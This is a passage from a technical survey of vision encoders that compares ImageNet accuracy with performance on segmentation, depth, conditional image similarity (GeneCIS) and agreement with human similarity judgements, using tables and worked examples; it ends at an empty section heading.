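Seeing what has happened since requires both kinds of score for the same models. A vision transformer computes a vector for each small patch of an image and usually another for the whole image. The ImageNet probe uses the whole-image vector. Segmentation and depth estimation are called dense tasks because they need an answer at every point, and their probes use the patch vectors. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) describes the usual probe for these tasks, which is linear, like the ImageNet probe.

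The usual score for segmentation is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each class,

IoU = (pixels in both the prediction and the true region) / (pixels in either)

If a model marks 100 pixels as dog, the dog covers 120, and 80 pixels are in both areas, the IoU is 80 / 140, or 57%. The mIoU is the average IoU over all classes.

*DINOv3* gives results of both kinds for seven encoders. The second column of scores below is average accuracy on 12 smaller classification datasets, and ADE20k is a segmentation benchmark. The last column is the typical error in estimating distances in indoor scenes (NYUv2), so lower is better.

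| Encoder | Learned from | ImageNet (%) | 12 small datasets (%) | ADE20k (mIoU) | Depth error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE | Images and text | 89.3 | 94.5 | 38.9 | 0.590 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and text | 89.1 | 93.7 | 42.7 | 0.494 |
| DINOv3 | Images | 88.4 | 93.0 | 55.9 | 0.309 |
| AM-RADIO | Several other models | 88.0 | 93.9 | 53.0 | 0.340 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 87.3 | 92.6 | 49.5 | 0.372 |
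| Web-DINO | Images | 85.9 | 90.2 | 42.7 | 0.466 |
| Franca | Images | 84.8 | 87.7 | 46.3 | 0.445 |

PE ranks first on ImageNet but last on both dense tasks. DINOv3 scores 0.9 points lower than PE on ImageNet but 17 points higher in segmentation. Franca, the weakest classifier here, still beats PE and SigLIP 2 on both dense tasks.

Calculated from the table, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the 12 small classification datasets is 0.96, while the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and segmentation performance is −0.04. Seven models within 4.5 points of each other on ImageNet would normally be too few to say much about a correlation. But the narrow range of ImageNet scores cannot be the whole reason for the missing relation with segmentation, because the same seven models show a strong relation with classification.

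The contrast is just as large when the task is to find the main object in a picture without any training on boxes or labels. In one standard test, a version of the original 2021 DINO with about 21 million weights locates the object in 61.1% of images. DINOv2, with 1.1 billion weights, locates it in 55.6%, and PE in 14.2%.

Comparisons like these are harder for smaller models. *CanViT* (2026) reports that, for their smaller transformers, the makers of DINOv3 published accuracy only on corrected ImageNet labels, so it trained its own probes to obtain the standard score.

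Detection results are less informative because the strongest systems score nearly the same. On the COCO benchmark, *DINOv3* lists scores from 64.1 to 65.6 on a measure of both labeling and box placement. The lowest score and one of the highest, 65.4, come from the same encoder, EVA-02, with two different detectors. A large detector with millions of training examples can make up for much of what an encoder lacks. However, the DINOv3 system reached 65.6 with a frozen encoder and 100 million trained weights, while the others trained at least 300 million.

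### Training objectives and layers

An encoder's performance on dense prediction tasks depends heavily on its training objective. *PoseBench* (2026) reports that an earlier comparison of dozens of models across classification, detection and segmentation found that the type of supervision and the training procedure mattered more than scale.

Models such as CLIP and PE learn by matching a whole image to its caption. In a photo of a dog on grass, this objective doesn't require the vector for a grass patch to describe grass, and matching may work better if every patch carries information about the dog. DINOv3 adds an objective for individual patches, but its paper reports that this was not enough in a long training run. ImageNet accuracy rose throughout, while segmentation improved for about 200,000 steps and then declined, falling below its early level in the largest model. Meanwhile, the patch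 vectors grew more similar to the whole-image vector, and unrelated patches began to resemble each other.

Their remedy, called Gram anchoring, uses an earlier copy of the model as a reference. It compares how similar the patches of an image are to one another in the two models:

loss = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

Each row of X_S is the current model's vector for one patch, scaled to length 1, and X_G holds the earlier model's vectors. The product X Xᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair of patches. Suppose an image has one patch of dog and one of grass, and their similarity was 0.1 in the earlier model and is now 0.5. The pair appears twice in the product, so the loss is 2 × 0.4² = 0.32. The vectors can change as long as the similarities between them stay the same.

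This was one of the most valuable changes in the project. It raised the ADE20k score from 50.3 to 55.7 and cut the depth error from 0.307 to 0.281, even though ImageNet accuracy fell slightly, from 88.2% to 88.0%.

Image classification and depth estimation can improve together. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) added a training target based on the boundaries between regions to a DINO-style method. Compared with an otherwise identical model, nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet rose from 81.6% to 82.4%, and the share of pixels with a nearly correct depth rose from 81.4% to 84.9%. The boundary target alone produced most of the depth gain but had no effect on classification.

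Models that learn from text can also have good dense features. *TIPSv2* (2026) presents an image–text encoder whose training also links text to individual patches. It beat a DINOv3 model of the same size on four of six tests covering segmentation, depth, zero-shot ImageNet accuracy and matching images with text. The DINOv3 model had learned from a larger model that had six times as many weights as its TIPSv2 counterpart and was trained on 15 times as many images.

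PE's low scores also depend on which layer is used. The dense probes in the table read the last layer, but *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduced the model, reports that its best embeddings for many tasks lie in the middle layers. A second version, PEspatial, was therefore trained to bring spatial information to the output, partly by imitating a segmentation model. In the same tests, PEspatial scores 49.3 on ADE20k, 10.4 points more than PE, and reduces the depth error from 0.590 to 0.362. With a full detector it reaches 66.0 on COCO, a record when the paper appeared.

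## Conditional image similarity: the GeneCIS benchmark

In every task so far, a model predicts the same kind of thing for each image, such as an object's name, outline or distance. Similarity is less definite, because two images can be alike in one way and different in another. Someone with a photograph of a black car on a bridge might want pictures of the same bridge, the same car, or any black car.

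Conditional image similarity is similarity with respect to a stated condition. A model gets a reference image, a condition in words and a set of target images, and computes a score for each target:

f(target; reference, condition)

A conditional similarity model scores each target image by f(target; reference, condition), then ranks the targets by this score. An ordinary embedding model leaves out the condition and computes f(target; reference), usually as a cosine similarity. Vaze, Carion and Misra built a benchmark for the conditional task in *GeneCIS* (2023) and compared results on it with ImageNet accuracy. They found that a gain of ten percentage points on ImageNet comes with a gain of only about one point on GeneCIS, and they describe the two scores as weakly correlated.

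### Why one fixed embedding is not enough

A hypothetical embedding has only two numbers, one for shape (1 for a square, −1 for a circle) and one for colour (1 for red, −1 for blue). The reference is a red square, (1, 1), and the targets are a blue square, (1, −1), and a red circle, (−1, 1). The blue square should rank first if the condition is "shape", and the red circle if it is "colour".

Both targets have a cosine similarity of 0 to the reference, so they tie. Doubling the shape number changes the vectors to (2, 1), (2, −1) and (−2, 1). The similarities become (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6 for the blue square and (−4 + 1)/5 = −0.6 for the red circle. The blue square now ranks first under both conditions, which is right for shape and wrong for colour. Doubling the colour number instead would rank the red circle first, which is right for colour and wrong for shape. A fixed embedding gives the targets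 only one order, so it can't be right for both conditions.

A model that uses the condition can change the weights to match it. For "colour", it multiplies the shape number by 0 and keeps the colour number unchanged. The reference becomes (0, 1) and the targets become (0, −1) and (0, 1), so the red circle is the closer match, with a similarity of 1 against −1. The original embedding already contained the colours, but the comparison gave them too little weight.

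CLIP behaves much like the embedding with the doubled shape number. In *FocalLens*, Hsieh, Vasu and colleagues (2025) generated 500 pictures of each combination of four shapes and four colours. They ranked pictures by their CLIP similarity to a query and measured mean average precision (mAP), which is the mean of the average precision over all queries. Each correct picture in a query's ranking has a precision, the share of pictures down to that rank that are correct, and the query's average precision is the mean of these values. If the correct pictures are at ranks 1 and 4, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 75%.

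CLIP's mAP was 57 when the correct pictures had the same colour as the query, 90 when they had the same shape, and 99 when they had the same colour and shape. The score of 99 shows that CLIP distinguishes the colours, because otherwise it would rank blue squares as high as red ones when the query was a red square.

The colour score is low because images that match only in shape rank above images that match only in colour. Suppose an embedding recognises everything perfectly but ranks by shape before colour. For a red square, it ranks all the red squares first, then squares of the three other colours, then other red shapes, then the rest. The red squares are a quarter of the correct answers for colour, and precision on them is 100%. The other red shapes come after all the wrongly coloured squares, so precision on them starts at 25%, rises to 57% and averages 1 − ln(7/4), or 44%. The mAP for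 colour is then 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 44 = 58, almost exactly CLIP's score.

Getting better at judging similarity by an attribute such as colour does little to raise a model's ImageNet accuracy. A red car and a blue car of the same type belong to the same ImageNet class, so a model can classify both correctly while almost ignoring their colour.

### Four tasks and their distractors

GeneCIS (General Conditional Image Similarity) has four tasks. In each, the condition concerns either an object or an attribute, and the target image should either match the reference image in that respect or differ from it.

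| Task | Reference | Condition | Correct target | Targets per question | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on an attribute | White laptop | "color" | Another white laptop | 10 | 2,000 |
| Change an attribute | Green train | "olive green" | Olive-green train | 15 | 2,112 |
| Focus on an object | Scene with a refrigerator | "refrigerator" | Similar scene, also with a refrigerator | 15 | 1,960 |
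| Change an object | Train station | "ceiling" | Train station with a visible ceiling | 15 | 1,960 |

The attribute tasks use pictures of single objects, cropped from photographs with detailed attribute labels. The object tasks use whole scenes from the COCO detection benchmark and treat two scenes as similar if they contain many of the same kinds of object. No model may be trained on any of the four tasks.

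The wrong targets, called distractors, make both the reference image and the condition necessary. For the green train, nine distractors are olive green but not trains, and five are trains of the wrong colour. A model that recognised olive green perfectly but ignored the reference image would have to guess among ten candidates and be right 10% of the time. One that recognised trains perfectly but ignored the condition would have to guess among six and be right 17% of the time.

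Some older benchmarks lacked this protection. For example, CIRR also combines a reference image with a text, but Vaze and colleagues found that CLIP scored over 60% on one version of it using the text alone, about as well as the best systems.

The main measure on GeneCIS is Recall@1, the percentage of questions for which the correct target ranks first. Recall@3 is the percentage for which it ranks in the top three. Guessing gives a Recall@1 of 10% on the task with ten targets and 6.7% on each of the three tasks with fifteen, for an average of 7.5%.

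| Method (Recall@1, %) | Focus on attribute | Change attribute | Focus on object | Change object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| CLIP, text only | 10.2 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| CLIP, image only | 17.7 | 11.9 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| CLIP, image and text averaged | 15.6 | 12.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 12.6 |
| Network trained on CIRR | 15.1 | 12.1 | 13.5 | 15.4 | 14.0 |
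| Network trained on mined captions (Vaze and colleagues' method) | 19.0 | 16.6 | 14.7 | 16.8 | 16.8 |

CLIP with text alone is barely better than guessing. Averaging the text and image embeddings helps a little, but it isn't the reweighting that the task needs. The similarity of a target to the average is, up to scale,

(reference + condition) · target = reference · target + condition · target

The last term measures how well the target matches the word "color", and it does not depend on the reference's color. On the focus-on-attribute task, where the condition names only a type of attribute, adding the text lowers Recall@1 from 17.7% to 15.6%.

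Even the best method in the table gets five out of six questions wrong. Vaze and colleagues also built a special solution for each task, using their knowledge of how they had made the task. For "color", for example, the program uses CLIP to identify the laptop's colour, then searches for that colour. These solutions average only 18.2%.

Some of the errors may come from the benchmark itself. Its creators call it "GeneCIS v0" because they found noise in the labels it inherits from other datasets. For instance, some ceiling lights are labeled "ceiling", and people disagree about what counts as "wide". People can easily answer the example questions in the paper, but without a measured human score, nobody knows how close to 100% a perfect model could get.

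### Ten points on ImageNet for one on GeneCIS

Vaze and colleagues tested the effect of ImageNet accuracy by repeating their experiment with six versions of CLIP as the backbone, the pretrained network a method builds on. Four were ResNets and two were vision transformers, with zero-shot ImageNet accuracies of roughly 60% to 70%. They plotted each backbone's ImageNet accuracy against its average Recall@1 on GeneCIS, both for their own method and for simple averaging of image and text.

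"Ten points for one" describes a slope of 0.1, and a small slope can go with a perfect correlation. The paper gives no correlation coefficient, but the formula for range restriction shows which values are possible. The six ImageNet accuracies have a standard deviation of about 4 points, so a slope of 0.1 accounts for a standard deviation of 0.4 points on GeneCIS. If the backbones scatter around the line with a standard deviation of e points, then

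r = 0.4 / √(0.4² + e²)

The correlation r would be 0.89 if e were 0.2, which is how much the method's score varies between training runs with different random seeds. It would be 0.62 if e were 0.5, and 0.37 if e were 1. The slope is therefore compatible with either a strong or a weak correlation.

The backbones do not rank in exactly the same order on GeneCIS as on ImageNet. The method scored highest with ViT-B/16, at 17.6%, although the ResNet RN50x16 is slightly more accurate on ImageNet. But six backbones are too few to measure a correlation well, since r would have to exceed 0.81 to differ significantly from zero.

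The GeneCIS scores are also imprecise. With about 8,000 questions, a Recall@1 near 15% has a standard error of 0.4 points, and a one-point gain is only 80 more correct answers. Faulty questions would also make real gains look smaller. If a fifth of the questions had no valid answer, a 1.25-point gain on the rest would appear as 1 point overall.

Percentage points also exaggerate the contrast, because ImageNet accuracy is near the middle of its range and the GeneCIS score is near the bottom. On a logit scale, a rise from 60% to 70% is 0.44 and a rise from 14% to 15% is 0.08, so the slope is 0.18 rather than 0.1.

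Allowing for lucky guesses raises the slope further. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, a Recall@1 of 14% means it knows the answer to (14 − 7.5)/92.5 = 7.0% of the questions, and 15% means 8.1%. The difference is 0.15 logits, which gives a slope of 0.35. That is still well below the 0.92 that Andreassen and colleagues found for ImageNetV2, so the choice of scale explains only part of the small slope.

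The plot is also limited to CLIP backbones from OpenAI, which share a training objective and training data and differ mainly in design and size. It therefore provides good evidence about scaling up CLIP, but little about supervised or self-supervised models, whose ImageNet accuracy can rise for other reasons.

The practical conclusion still holds despite these objections. Training on mined captions raised Recall@1 by 4.2 points over simple averaging. If Recall@1 rises one point for every ten points of ImageNet accuracy, a backbone would need 42 more points of ImageNet accuracy to match that gain. None of the six backbones could improve that much, because they all already score above 58%.

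Vaze and colleagues contrast this with segmentation and detection, but for segmentation the recent encoders compared earlier no longer support that contrast.

### Learning conditions from captions

The mined training data comes from Conceptual Captions, a set of three million web images with captions. A parser extracts relationships from each caption. For example, "painting of a brown horse on a canvas" yields "horse, on, canvas". A filter then uses human ratings of how concrete words are to discard relationships that are hard to see in a picture.

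The program then pairs images whose relationships have the same subject but different objects. For example, a horse on a meadow can be the reference and a horse on a canvas the target, with "on canvas" as the condition. This gave 1.6 million such triplets without anyone labelling them.

A small network called a Combiner merges the embeddings of the reference and the condition into one vector, g. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the embeddings of the targets in a training batch and x₁ is the correct one, the loss is

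−log [ exp(g · x₁ / τ) / (sum of exp(g · x_j / τ) over all targets) ]

Lowering the loss moves g towards the correct target and away from the others. The constant τ, set to 0.01, controls how much weight the loss gives to the closest wrong targets.

Training on the triplets worked better than training on CIRR's 28,000 hand-made examples, which gave an average recall of 14.0%. Average recall was 15.0% without the filter for concrete words and 15.1% with CLIP's own weights frozen. Recall rose steadily with the number of triplets.

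CIRR comes from a related field, composed image retrieval, in which a user supplies an image and a change, such as "the same dress but in white". This corresponds to the two "change" tasks in GeneCIS. On MIT-States, another benchmark in that field, the model trained on the mined triplets reached a Recall@1 of 15.8% without training on MIT-States, compared with 15.6% for the best earlier model trained on it. On CIRR, it reached 27.3%, well below the 40.9% of a model trained on CIRR.

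Much of the later work on GeneCIS also comes from composed image retrieval. *Reason-before-Retrieve* (2024) uses a multimodal language model to infer a description of the image the user wants. It reports better results than earlier methods on all four GeneCIS tasks, and further large gains from scaling up the method's components.

*MagicLens* (2024) trains a model to find images given a reference image and a free-form instruction. In later comparisons, the model does better than plain CLIP when the condition is an object, but slightly worse when it is an attribute.

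### Changing the embedding to suit the condition

Other methods target the "focus" tasks and produce a different embedding of the same image for each condition. Hsieh and colleagues give CLIP's image network the condition as an extra input. They train it on images with questions and answers, so that it embeds a picture of a terrier in a green coat near "the dog is wearing a green cloth" for one question and near "the dog is a Yorkshire Terrier" for another. On the coloured shapes, this raised CLIP's mAP from 57 to 87 for colour and from 90 to 94 for shape.

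*Training-free Conditional Image Embedding Framework Leveraging Large Vision Language Models* (Kawarada, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) presents DIOR, a method that needs no training. DIOR gives a vision-language model the image and the prompt "Describe the image in one word regarding {condition}:". It then uses the vector that the model computes just before producing the word, rather than the word itself.

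They also tested whether the gain came from the condition or from a larger model. They used a stricter form of mAP that counts only as many top results as there are correct images. On generated pictures of cars, with colour as the condition, plain CLIP scored 5.8 and DIOR 14.7. When they left the condition out of the prompt, DIOR fell to 6.6, so nearly all the gain depended on the condition.

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CLAY*, keep CLIP's image embeddings and change only the comparison. For the condition "action", a language model writes about 100 phrases such as "a photo of running" and "a photo of jumping". CLIP embeds the phrases, and a standard matrix method finds the 50 directions in which those embeddings vary most. If the columns of V are these directions, each image embedding x becomes

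P x, where P = V Vᵀ

Applying P keeps the part of x that lies along the chosen directions and discards the rest. In the two-number example, the only direction for "colour" is (0, 1), so P turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), the same result as multiplying the shape number by 0. CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in different regions, so the method first rotates the image embeddings to align their average with the average phrase embedding.

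Since P adds no information about the image, any improvement must come from information already in CLIP's embedding. On generated pictures of everyday objects, mAP rose from 12.9 to 47.8 with colour as the condition. On pictures of simple shapes, it rose from 19.9 to 67.9 for colour but only from 18.1 to 22.2 for texture. Either CLIP's embedding contains little information about these textures, or the phrases do not identify it.

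The table compares these methods on the two "focus" tasks. Gaps mark scores that the papers discussed here do not list.

| Method | Attribute, Recall@1 (%) | Attribute, Recall@3 (%) | Object, Recall@1 (%) | Object, Recall@3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0 | 30.0 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| CLIP, image only | 17.7 | 41.9 | 9.3 | 26.2 |
| Mined captions | 19.0 | 41.5 | 14.7 | 36.1 |
| MagicLens | 15.5 | 39.1 | – | 35.5 |
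| FocalLens (CLIP version) | – | 43.3 | – | 43.7 |
| DIOR | 24.0 | 47.0 | 21.1 | 42.9 |
| CLAY (CLIP ViT-B) | 24.4 | 50.5 | – | – |

FocalLens's 43.7% and DIOR's 21.1% on objects are not directly comparable, because the first is Recall@3 and the second is Recall@1. On Recall@3, the two methods are less than a point apart. Which method scores higher can also depend on the measure. On attributes, mined captions beat plain CLIP by 1.3 points on Recall@1 but trail it by 0.4 points on Recall@3.

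Small differences in such tables mean little, partly because the methods use different backbones. *Preserve-and-Compose Training for Composed Image Retrieval* (2026) combines GeneCIS scores from its own runs of earlier models with scores copied from those models' papers.

Better results can also require more computation. The Combiner applies the condition only to the reference, so a search engine can store the embeddings of all its other images. Lim and colleagues applied the condition to the targets as well, which raised the method's average mAP on datasets of fine-grained classes, such as dog breeds and car models, from 30.2 to 40.7. But the model then had to process every image again for each new condition, which took 1.66 seconds instead of 0.04 for a collection of only 100 images. CLAY applies the condition to both the reference and the targets in about 0.09 seconds, because it only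 multiplies stored vectors by P.

Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Visual Representations*, show that the approach works beyond CLIP. They insert small layers that take text as input, with 21 million weights in total, into a frozen self-supervised model, DINOv2. They train these layers to mark the parts of an image that a phrase refers to. The resulting model, SteerViT, scores 25.4% Recall@1 on GeneCIS, compared with 9.6% for DINOv2.

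In another test, an image editor adds one of five small objects, such as a fruit bowl, to pictures of the same kind of room or outdoor scene. The model has to find another picture with the same added object, so guessing is right 20% of the time. DINOv2 got 43.7%, because it mostly matched the scenes, while SteerViT, given the object's name, got 96.0%. Giving SteerViT the wrong object's name lowered its accuracy by 48 points, which shows that it depends on the text. Adding a text embedding to CLIP's finished image embedding made almost no difference.

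### What larger backbones improve

None of these later papers appears to repeat the plot of GeneCIS scores against ImageNet accuracy with stronger backbones. The closest substitute on GeneCIS is to compare plain CLIP scores across papers. Hsieh and colleagues list a Recall@3 of 43.1% on attributes and 25.8% on objects, apparently for the large ViT-L/14 that their method starts from. The smaller ResNet used for the 2023 results scored 41.9% and 26.2%. The larger model is roughly ten points more accurate on ImageNet, but it scores only about a point higher on attributes and slightly lower on objects, which is close to what the original slope would suggest.

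Kawarada and colleagues made a more extreme comparison on other datasets, between CLIP ViT-L/14 and EVA-CLIP, a similar model with about 40 times as many weights. They gave neither model the condition. The scores use the same strict form of mAP as before.

| Condition | CLIP ViT-L/14 | EVA-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Car model (generated pictures) | 72.3 | 91.9 |
| Car model (photographs) | 43.0 | 67.7 |
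| Bird species | 33.3 | 60.2 |
| Clothing category | 12.1 | 15.3 |
| Clothing texture | 18.4 | 18.8 |
| Car colour | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Background colour | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Film genre (from posters) | 12.2 | 10.1 |

The larger model is much better at matching cars of the same model and birds of the same species, which resembles what ImageNet tests, but it is no better at matching colours. Lim and colleagues found the same pattern. Moving from a base-sized CLIP to a large one raised mAP on simple shapes from 61.7 to 71.1 when the condition was shape, but lowered it from 19.9 to 17.1 when the condition was colour.

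This pattern persists with methods that use the condition. With CLAY, the large CLIP model was better than the base model at matching dog breeds (87.0 against 79.3) but slightly worse at matching the colours of simple shapes (64.8 against 67.9).

These comparisons do not report ImageNet accuracy, so they cannot show how much GeneCIS performance changes with it. They do suggest that its predictive value depends on the condition. ImageNet accuracy is probably quite a good predictor of how well a model matches objects of the same kind, but a very poor one of how well it matches their colour. A single average over GeneCIS's more than 400 attributes and 100 objects would hide such a difference.

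### Asking people about one aspect at a time

GeneCIS takes its correct answers from existing labels, so nobody judged directly which target was most similar. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, collected about a million such judgements. They showed people three generated images and asked which was the odd one out in one aspect, such as lighting, pose or background. Five people judged each aspect of each set, and the researchers dropped an aspect if three or more couldn't tell.

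A model's score is how often a randomly chosen person agreed with its choice. Guessing gives 33.3%. DreamSim, a measure of overall similarity that ignores the condition, reached 50.5%. The best existing model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 58.4% when told which aspect to compare.

Two randomly chosen answers from people agreed 67.5% of the time, but a model can agree with people more often than that. For example, if four people choose one image and one chooses another, two answers drawn at random agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. A model that picks the majority's choice agrees with a random person 80% of the time.

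Training a model on the judgements raised agreement to 64.7%. Even this model could not fully separate an aspect from the objects in the picture. For example, when the reference showed a pair of ducks and the condition was the number of objects, the model scored other pairs of ducks higher than pairs of anything else.

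## Human judgements of similarity and relatedness

Wang and colleagues told people which aspect of the images to compare. Two tests measure how far models agree with people's judgements of similarity when no aspect is specified. In one, people see a small image patch and two damaged copies, and choose the copy that looks closer to the original. In the other, they see three different objects and pick the odd one out.

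### Which damaged copy is closer

The usual dataset for the patch test is BAPPS (the Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity dataset). Its patches are only 64 by 64 pixels, so that people attend to the damage rather than to what the picture shows. The damage includes noise, blur, shifts, compression and flaws left by programs that sharpen, colour or enlarge images.

Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, ran ImageNet classifiers on this test without training them for it. At several layers, a network computes a vector for each position in a patch. The distance between two patches compares these vectors position by position:

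d(x, x₀) = sum over layers of the average over positions of ‖y − y₀‖²

Here y and y₀ are the two patches' vectors at the same position, scaled to length 1. The network's choice is the copy with the smaller distance to the original, and its score is the percentage of people who chose the same copy. If four of five people prefer the left copy, choosing it scores 80 and choosing the other scores 20. The perceptual score is the average of these scores.

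Guessing scores 50, a network with random weights 64.3, and the best older hand-written formula 63.8. Kumar and colleagues put the human upper bound at 73.9, which reflects how much people disagree. A model could score higher, because always siding with the majority would score about 80 in their simulation. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives a human figure of 83%, which probably covers only the simpler distortions, on which people agree more often.

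### Agreement rises with accuracy, then falls

Kumar and colleagues trained their networks on ImageNet pictures shrunk to the size of the patches, so the accuracies are lower than usual. With standard settings, the better classifiers had lower perceptual scores. ResNet-18 reached 52.0% accuracy on ImageNet and a perceptual score of 68.5, while EfficientNet-B5 reached 66.3% and 67.2. AlexNet, from 2012, had a perceptual score of 68.9, higher than all the standard modern networks.

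They then removed layers from the ResNets to see how far this trend continued. The perceptual score rose to 69.1 with six layers, but with fewer than six, both the score and ImageNet accuracy fell. Among networks more accurate than the six-layer one, the correlation between accuracy and perceptual score was −0.84. ResNet-3 and ResNet-200 had similar perceptual scores, although their ImageNet accuracies differ by 45 points.

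Besides depth, the researchers varied width, training length, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and other settings across 722 networks. Most of these produced the same rise and fall in similarity scores. When they varied training length, the scores peaked at an ImageNet accuracy of only 15–25% for ResNets, within the first few passes through the data, and 40–50% for vision transformers. Dropout and label smoothing were the exceptions, because increasing either lowered both accuracy and similarity scores.

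| Network | Perceptual score, standard settings | Best score after scaling down one setting |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-6 | 69.1 | 69.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| ResNet-200 | 67.6 | 69.5 |
| ViT-B/8 | 67.6 | 68.9 |
| ViT-L/4 | 67.9 | 68.4 |

Stopping training early gave the largest gain for four of the five networks. All the trained networks in the main experiments score between 65.0 and 69.7, and training ResNet-50 to completion lowers its score by about a third of that range. With a slightly different distance formula, an early-stopped ResNet-6 reached 70.2, matching the best earlier network, an AlexNet trained on the human judgements.

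### Explanations that did not hold up

The obvious explanation is that good classifiers learn to ignore blur, since a blurred dog is still a dog, and so become poor at judging it. Kumar and colleagues tested this on patches where all the raters agreed, measuring how much farther from the original the network placed the worse copy than the better one. As ResNet-200 trained, the average margin stayed fairly constant while the perceptual score fell. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because an average can hide mistakes on individual patches.

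They tried several others:

- The distance formula compares matching positions, which is a bad idea if one copy has shifted. Two formulas that compare whole patches gave higher scores but the same rise and fall.
- The useful information might sit in one layer of the better classifiers. The third of four stages was best at every depth, and deeper networks were still worse there.
- ImageNet's fine distinctions, such as dog breeds, might distort the features. Training on fewer classes narrowed the gap between ResNet-6 and ResNet-200 but did not close it.
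- Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers, are known to hurt a related task, the transfer of artistic style. Removing them did not change the pattern.
- Poor judges of similarity might depend more on fine detail. In fact ResNet-6 depended on it more than ResNet-200 did.

Training one linear layer on the human judgements reduced ResNet-200's deficit from 1.5 points to 0.8. Some of the deficit therefore seems to come from how much weight the distance gives to each feature rather than from what the features contain, but nobody has yet explained the rest.

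### Other distortions, and perceptual losses

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) also found that agreement with people fell as ImageNet accuracy rose, using a different dataset. This dataset, TID2013, has 25 photographs, each distorted in 24 ways at five strengths, with human ratings of the distorted versions. The study compared each rating with the distance between a transformer's outputs for the original and the distorted photograph. Larger transformers agreed less with people, and so did those that had seen the same images more often during training. Increasing the number of different training images from 1.3 million to 13 million made little difference.

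Engineers also use distances of this kind to train networks, such as those that enlarge small photographs. Comparing a network's output with the true photograph pixel by pixel tends to be a poor guide to what people see, so engineers often compare the features that a second, pretrained network computes for the two images. This is called a perceptual loss. One might expect networks with higher ImageNet accuracy to supply better features for it.

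Pihlgren, Nikolaidou and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Performance Analysis of Deep Perceptual Loss Networks*, tested 14 ImageNet networks, at four layers each, on the BAPPS patches and on three tasks in which the features help to train another model. They found no positive correlation between performance and ImageNet accuracy on any of the four benchmarks. The VGG networks without batch normalisation did best overall, although their ImageNet accuracy is only 69–72%. The choice of layer mattered at least as much as the choice of network.

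They published each network's average ranking, from which one can calculate rank correlations between ImageNet accuracy and performance:

| Task | Rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judging damaged patches (BAPPS) | −0.82 |
| Enlarging photographs | −0.47 |
| Compressing images for later classification | −0.27 |
| Tracing roads in aerial photographs | 0.06 |

With 14 networks, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.54 in absolute value to be statistically significant. By that standard, the results reproduce the decline on the patch test, but for perceptual losses we can safely conclude only that higher ImageNet accuracy doesn't help. Pihlgren and colleagues could neither confirm nor refute that performance on perceptual losses rises and then falls as ImageNet accuracy increases. They thought settling this would take orders of magnitude more networks. Only two of their networks,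 AlexNet and SqueezeNet, score below 69% on ImageNet. They also left out early-stopped networks, the kind that did best for Kumar and colleagues, because each test of a perceptual loss requires training another model.

Modern models can still be useful for judging distortions. *CLPIPS* (2026) cites 2025 work by Ghildyal and colleagues in which features from large pretrained models improved low-level similarity measures. Those models differ from ImageNet classifiers in their training data and objectives as well as in accuracy.

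The training objective alone can affect how closely a model agrees with people. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained networks both to classify images and to model which images are likely, varying the balance between the two while keeping the design and data fixed. On all six comparisons with people, including BAPPS, a mixture agreed better than pure classification, which is how most ImageNet models learn, and better than pure modelling of likely images.

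### The odd one out

The second test concerns what objects are, and blur hardly matters. Nearly everyone picks the candelabra as the odd one out when the other two objects are a cat and a dog, but people's choices differ when the other two are a knife and a table.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) uses 1.46 million such choices, made by 5,301 people about pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. A model pairs the two images whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity, and the third is its odd one out. Chance accuracy is again 33.3%. Because people disagree, no model can exceed about 67.2%, a limit estimated from 1,000 triplets each judged by 25 people.

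Across all the models, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people was 0.099, so a straight line accounts for 1% of the variation. A narrow range of models can't explain the weak correlation, since they run from AlexNet to a giant transformer trained on three billion images. The test format can't explain it either, because ImageNet accuracy predicted the results very well when Muttenthaler and colleagues took the answers from the broad categories of CIFAR-100 instead of from people. In those triplets, two images shared a category and the third did not.

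Controlled comparisons indicate that a network's training objective affects its agreement with people more than its design or size does. ResNet-50 networks trained with different objectives differed substantially in their agreement with people. Networks with different designs but the same objective agreed with people about equally well, even though their ImageNet accuracies varied a lot. The number of weights made no difference. Among self-supervised models, SimCLR and MoCo-v2, which are also trained to push different images apart, agreed with people more than SwAV and two others that are trained only to match copies of the same image. SwAV and those two models are more accurate on ImageNet.

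Training data also mattered, but more natural data did not always help. Models trained on image–text pairs or on very large labelled collections did best after the researchers adjusted the embeddings, as described below. Models trained on EcoSet were less human-like than those trained on ImageNet, although EcoSet was designed to make them more so. Results also varied by image category. Image–text models were good at animals but among the worst at vehicles before the adjustment.

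The same conclusions held on two smaller datasets, in which people arranged pictures on a screen so that similar ones lay close together. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) later reported similar findings in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. For each of 162 models, they took the similarities the model computes between object images and broke them down into 50 dimensions, such as one on which all the animals score highly. Some dimensions recur in many models and others appear in only one. Neither a model's size nor its performance explained how common its dimensions were, but models with more of the common ones predicted human similarity judgements better.

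### Training on human judgements

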